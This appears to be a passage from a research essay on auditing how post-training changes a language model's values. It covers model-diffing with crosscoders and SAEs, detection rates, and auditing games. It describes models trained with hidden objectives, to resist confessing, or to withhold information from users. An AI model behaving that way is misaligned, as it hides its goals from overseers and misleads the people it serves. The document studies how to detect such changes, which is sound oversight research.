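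Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate example replies. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its replies about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

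Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because its replies come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The stance score can't show whether a model trained on these replies came to favour neutrality or copied a cautious way of talking.

Later training on human preferences generally changed the scores less, and the researchers describe its effect as minimal. But on climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration. The researchers attribute the generally small shifts to the data, because the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in length, tone and style. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, another method, DPO, raised support for immigration by 53 points. So preference training can change stances substantially, but with ordinary preference data it usually changes them little.

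Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the model's matches with each group, its agreement score is

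$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

On questions covered in training, the score usually leaned further than the data did. It also moved in the same direction on questions left out of training, but by less. This is some evidence that the change was broad, but a model that had learned to play a typical Democrat would show the same pattern.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how firmly they hold a preference. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage changed 10% of their answers under one intervention, while those that had leaned Republican from the start changed 2%. Liu and colleagues pooled all scores below 0.4, so the second group may simply have held more extreme views. Even so, a change in values has to last, and a single score doesn't measure whether it will.

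A dictionary comparison might show why one preference is firmer than another, or whether a stance comes from a persona. Neither group tried one.

### The case for an open search, and the objections

The optimists' best argument is that a dictionary can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call "unknown unknowns". A rise in refusals, by contrast, is easy to notice without a dictionary. Comparison also leaves researchers with fewer latents to examine. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only about one latent in 550 was chat-only.

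A short list of exclusive latents can miss the change that matters. In the refusal case, both versions of the model may have the same features for danger and refusal, and the update may only have strengthened the link between them. A crosscoder could then class both features as shared. The best response is to rank all latents by how much their activation rose, as OpenAI's researchers did to find the toxic persona latent. If neither feature became more active, an auditor could add the same amount of the danger direction to both versions and see which one refuses more.

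Sceptics also argue that a new priority could be hidden in the crosscoder's error term, which mattered about as much to Gemma's output as the latents did. This doesn't undermine a latent that has passed a steering test, and the auditor can measure the problem by adding only the error term to the old version's activations and counting refusals. If refusals rise, the dictionary has missed something important, even if nobody can interpret it.

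Barez and colleagues warn that dictionaries can't currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an existing one that it rotated, meaning that it changed the feature's direction. If the later layers changed to match the rotation, the model behaves as before. Steering only the fine-tuned model won't reveal this, because subtracting a danger feature would reduce refusals whether the feature was new or rotated. The auditor should steer each model along its own version of the direction, both of which a crosscoder supplies, and compare the effects. If the effects are equally strong, the rotation probably had no consequence.

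Results also depend on the text used for the comparison. Auditors can add the models' own conversations and records of real use, but rare triggers may still be absent. A phrase that occurs on average once in a billion tokens has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200 million.

One possible reply is to exaggerate the update. If $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' weights, the auditor can run a model with weights

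$$W_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}})$$

and set $\alpha$ above 1. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* cites experiments in which this strengthened emergent misalignment, and its authors suggest trying something similar with activations. It could make a rare behaviour common enough to notice. Whether it would reveal a behaviour that depends on a secret password is much less clear.

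### What each verdict requires

An auditor who reports a change can support the claim by steering both versions of the model and predicting their behaviour in new situations. A report of no change can't be supported this way because there is nothing to steer, so its value depends on how often the method detects real changes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an update changed the model's values, and the comparison method never raises false alarms. If the method detects 90% of such changes, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it detects half of them, the chance falls only to 11%. If nobody knows the detection rate, the chance after finding nothing could be anywhere from near 0% to the original 20%.

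Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in ten out of ten cases, which is the closest available result to a detection rate. All ten were narrow fine-tunes, and with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured misses and false alarms only on simulated activations.

Wu and Che fit their shared dictionary to a new model and then train an SAE on whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained. To test this, they planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models. They report that a latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked ninth in a pairwise crosscoder and twelfth in an ordinary SAE. But the ranking compared prompts that bring out the objective with prompts that don't, so it required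 knowledge that an auditor would lack. The method can also miss a value change common to the whole industry. If every reference model had become more cautious, the same caution in a new model would look normal.

Measuring a detection rate also requires models that really changed. Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the AuditBench models, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. The other six may show their behaviours more weakly or on other prompts, but counting a failure to detect them as an ordinary miss could understate how well a tool works.

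No study so far has reported a detection rate for value changes that arise in ordinary post-training. A null result therefore means only that one tool detected no change on one body of text.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a model's hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game with a model they had trained to pursue whatever it believed its reward model would favour. A reward model is the system that scores replies during training. The trained behaviour is close to a planted value, because the model pursued the same goal in many situations. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that 52 reward-model biases were involved.

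Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The result is a good argument for giving auditors that access, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that an AI agent could play such games repeatedly. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. A tool that generated many varied text-completion prompts raised the rate to 58.0%. The SAE helped most on the model sceptical of AI regulation, but even there the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

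Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest models, tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One planted behaviour, strong concern for animal welfare, looks very much like a value. Models trained to have it withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting with the model, so detecting a value that shows in ordinary replies may not require a dictionary.

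Neither game tested a crosscoder or a diff-SAE, and neither asked investigators to tell a new value from new knowledge or a new persona.

### An experiment that could settle it

The GPT-4o test described earlier would show whether a comparison can flag a bad update. Testing whether it can detect a change in values requires a set of updates that produce similar behavior. A team of builders would start with one chat model and make versions with new facts about dangers, a refusal habit, a cautious character, or a higher priority on preventing harm. They would adjust all four kinds until refusals on a public test rose from 5% to 20%. A fifth kind would have harmless updates that don't increase refusals.

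The builders should mix these changes into ordinary post-training, since narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. When training the priority versions, they should demonstrate caution in many styles without teaching new facts about danger. Before any audit, they should check that these versions are also more cautious outside chat, for instance when an agent must choose between a fast way of deleting files and a reversible one.

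Three groups of auditors would get equal time and wouldn't know which version was which. The first would see only the model's replies, the second could also use internal tools that need no trained dictionary, and the third would also have a crosscoder and a diff-SAE. For each version, every group would give a probability for each of the five explanations and predict how the model would act in situations the group hadn't tested. The dictionaries would be worth training only if the third group did clearly better than the other two, especially at distinguishing a new priority from a new persona.

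A method would have to recognise 29 out of 29 priority changes to show with 95% confidence that it recognises at least 90% of such changes. Testing it on 29 updates of each of the other four kinds as well would bring the total to 145 rounds of post-training. That is realistic for small models but not for the largest ones, so researchers would still have to check whether the detection rate holds as models grow.
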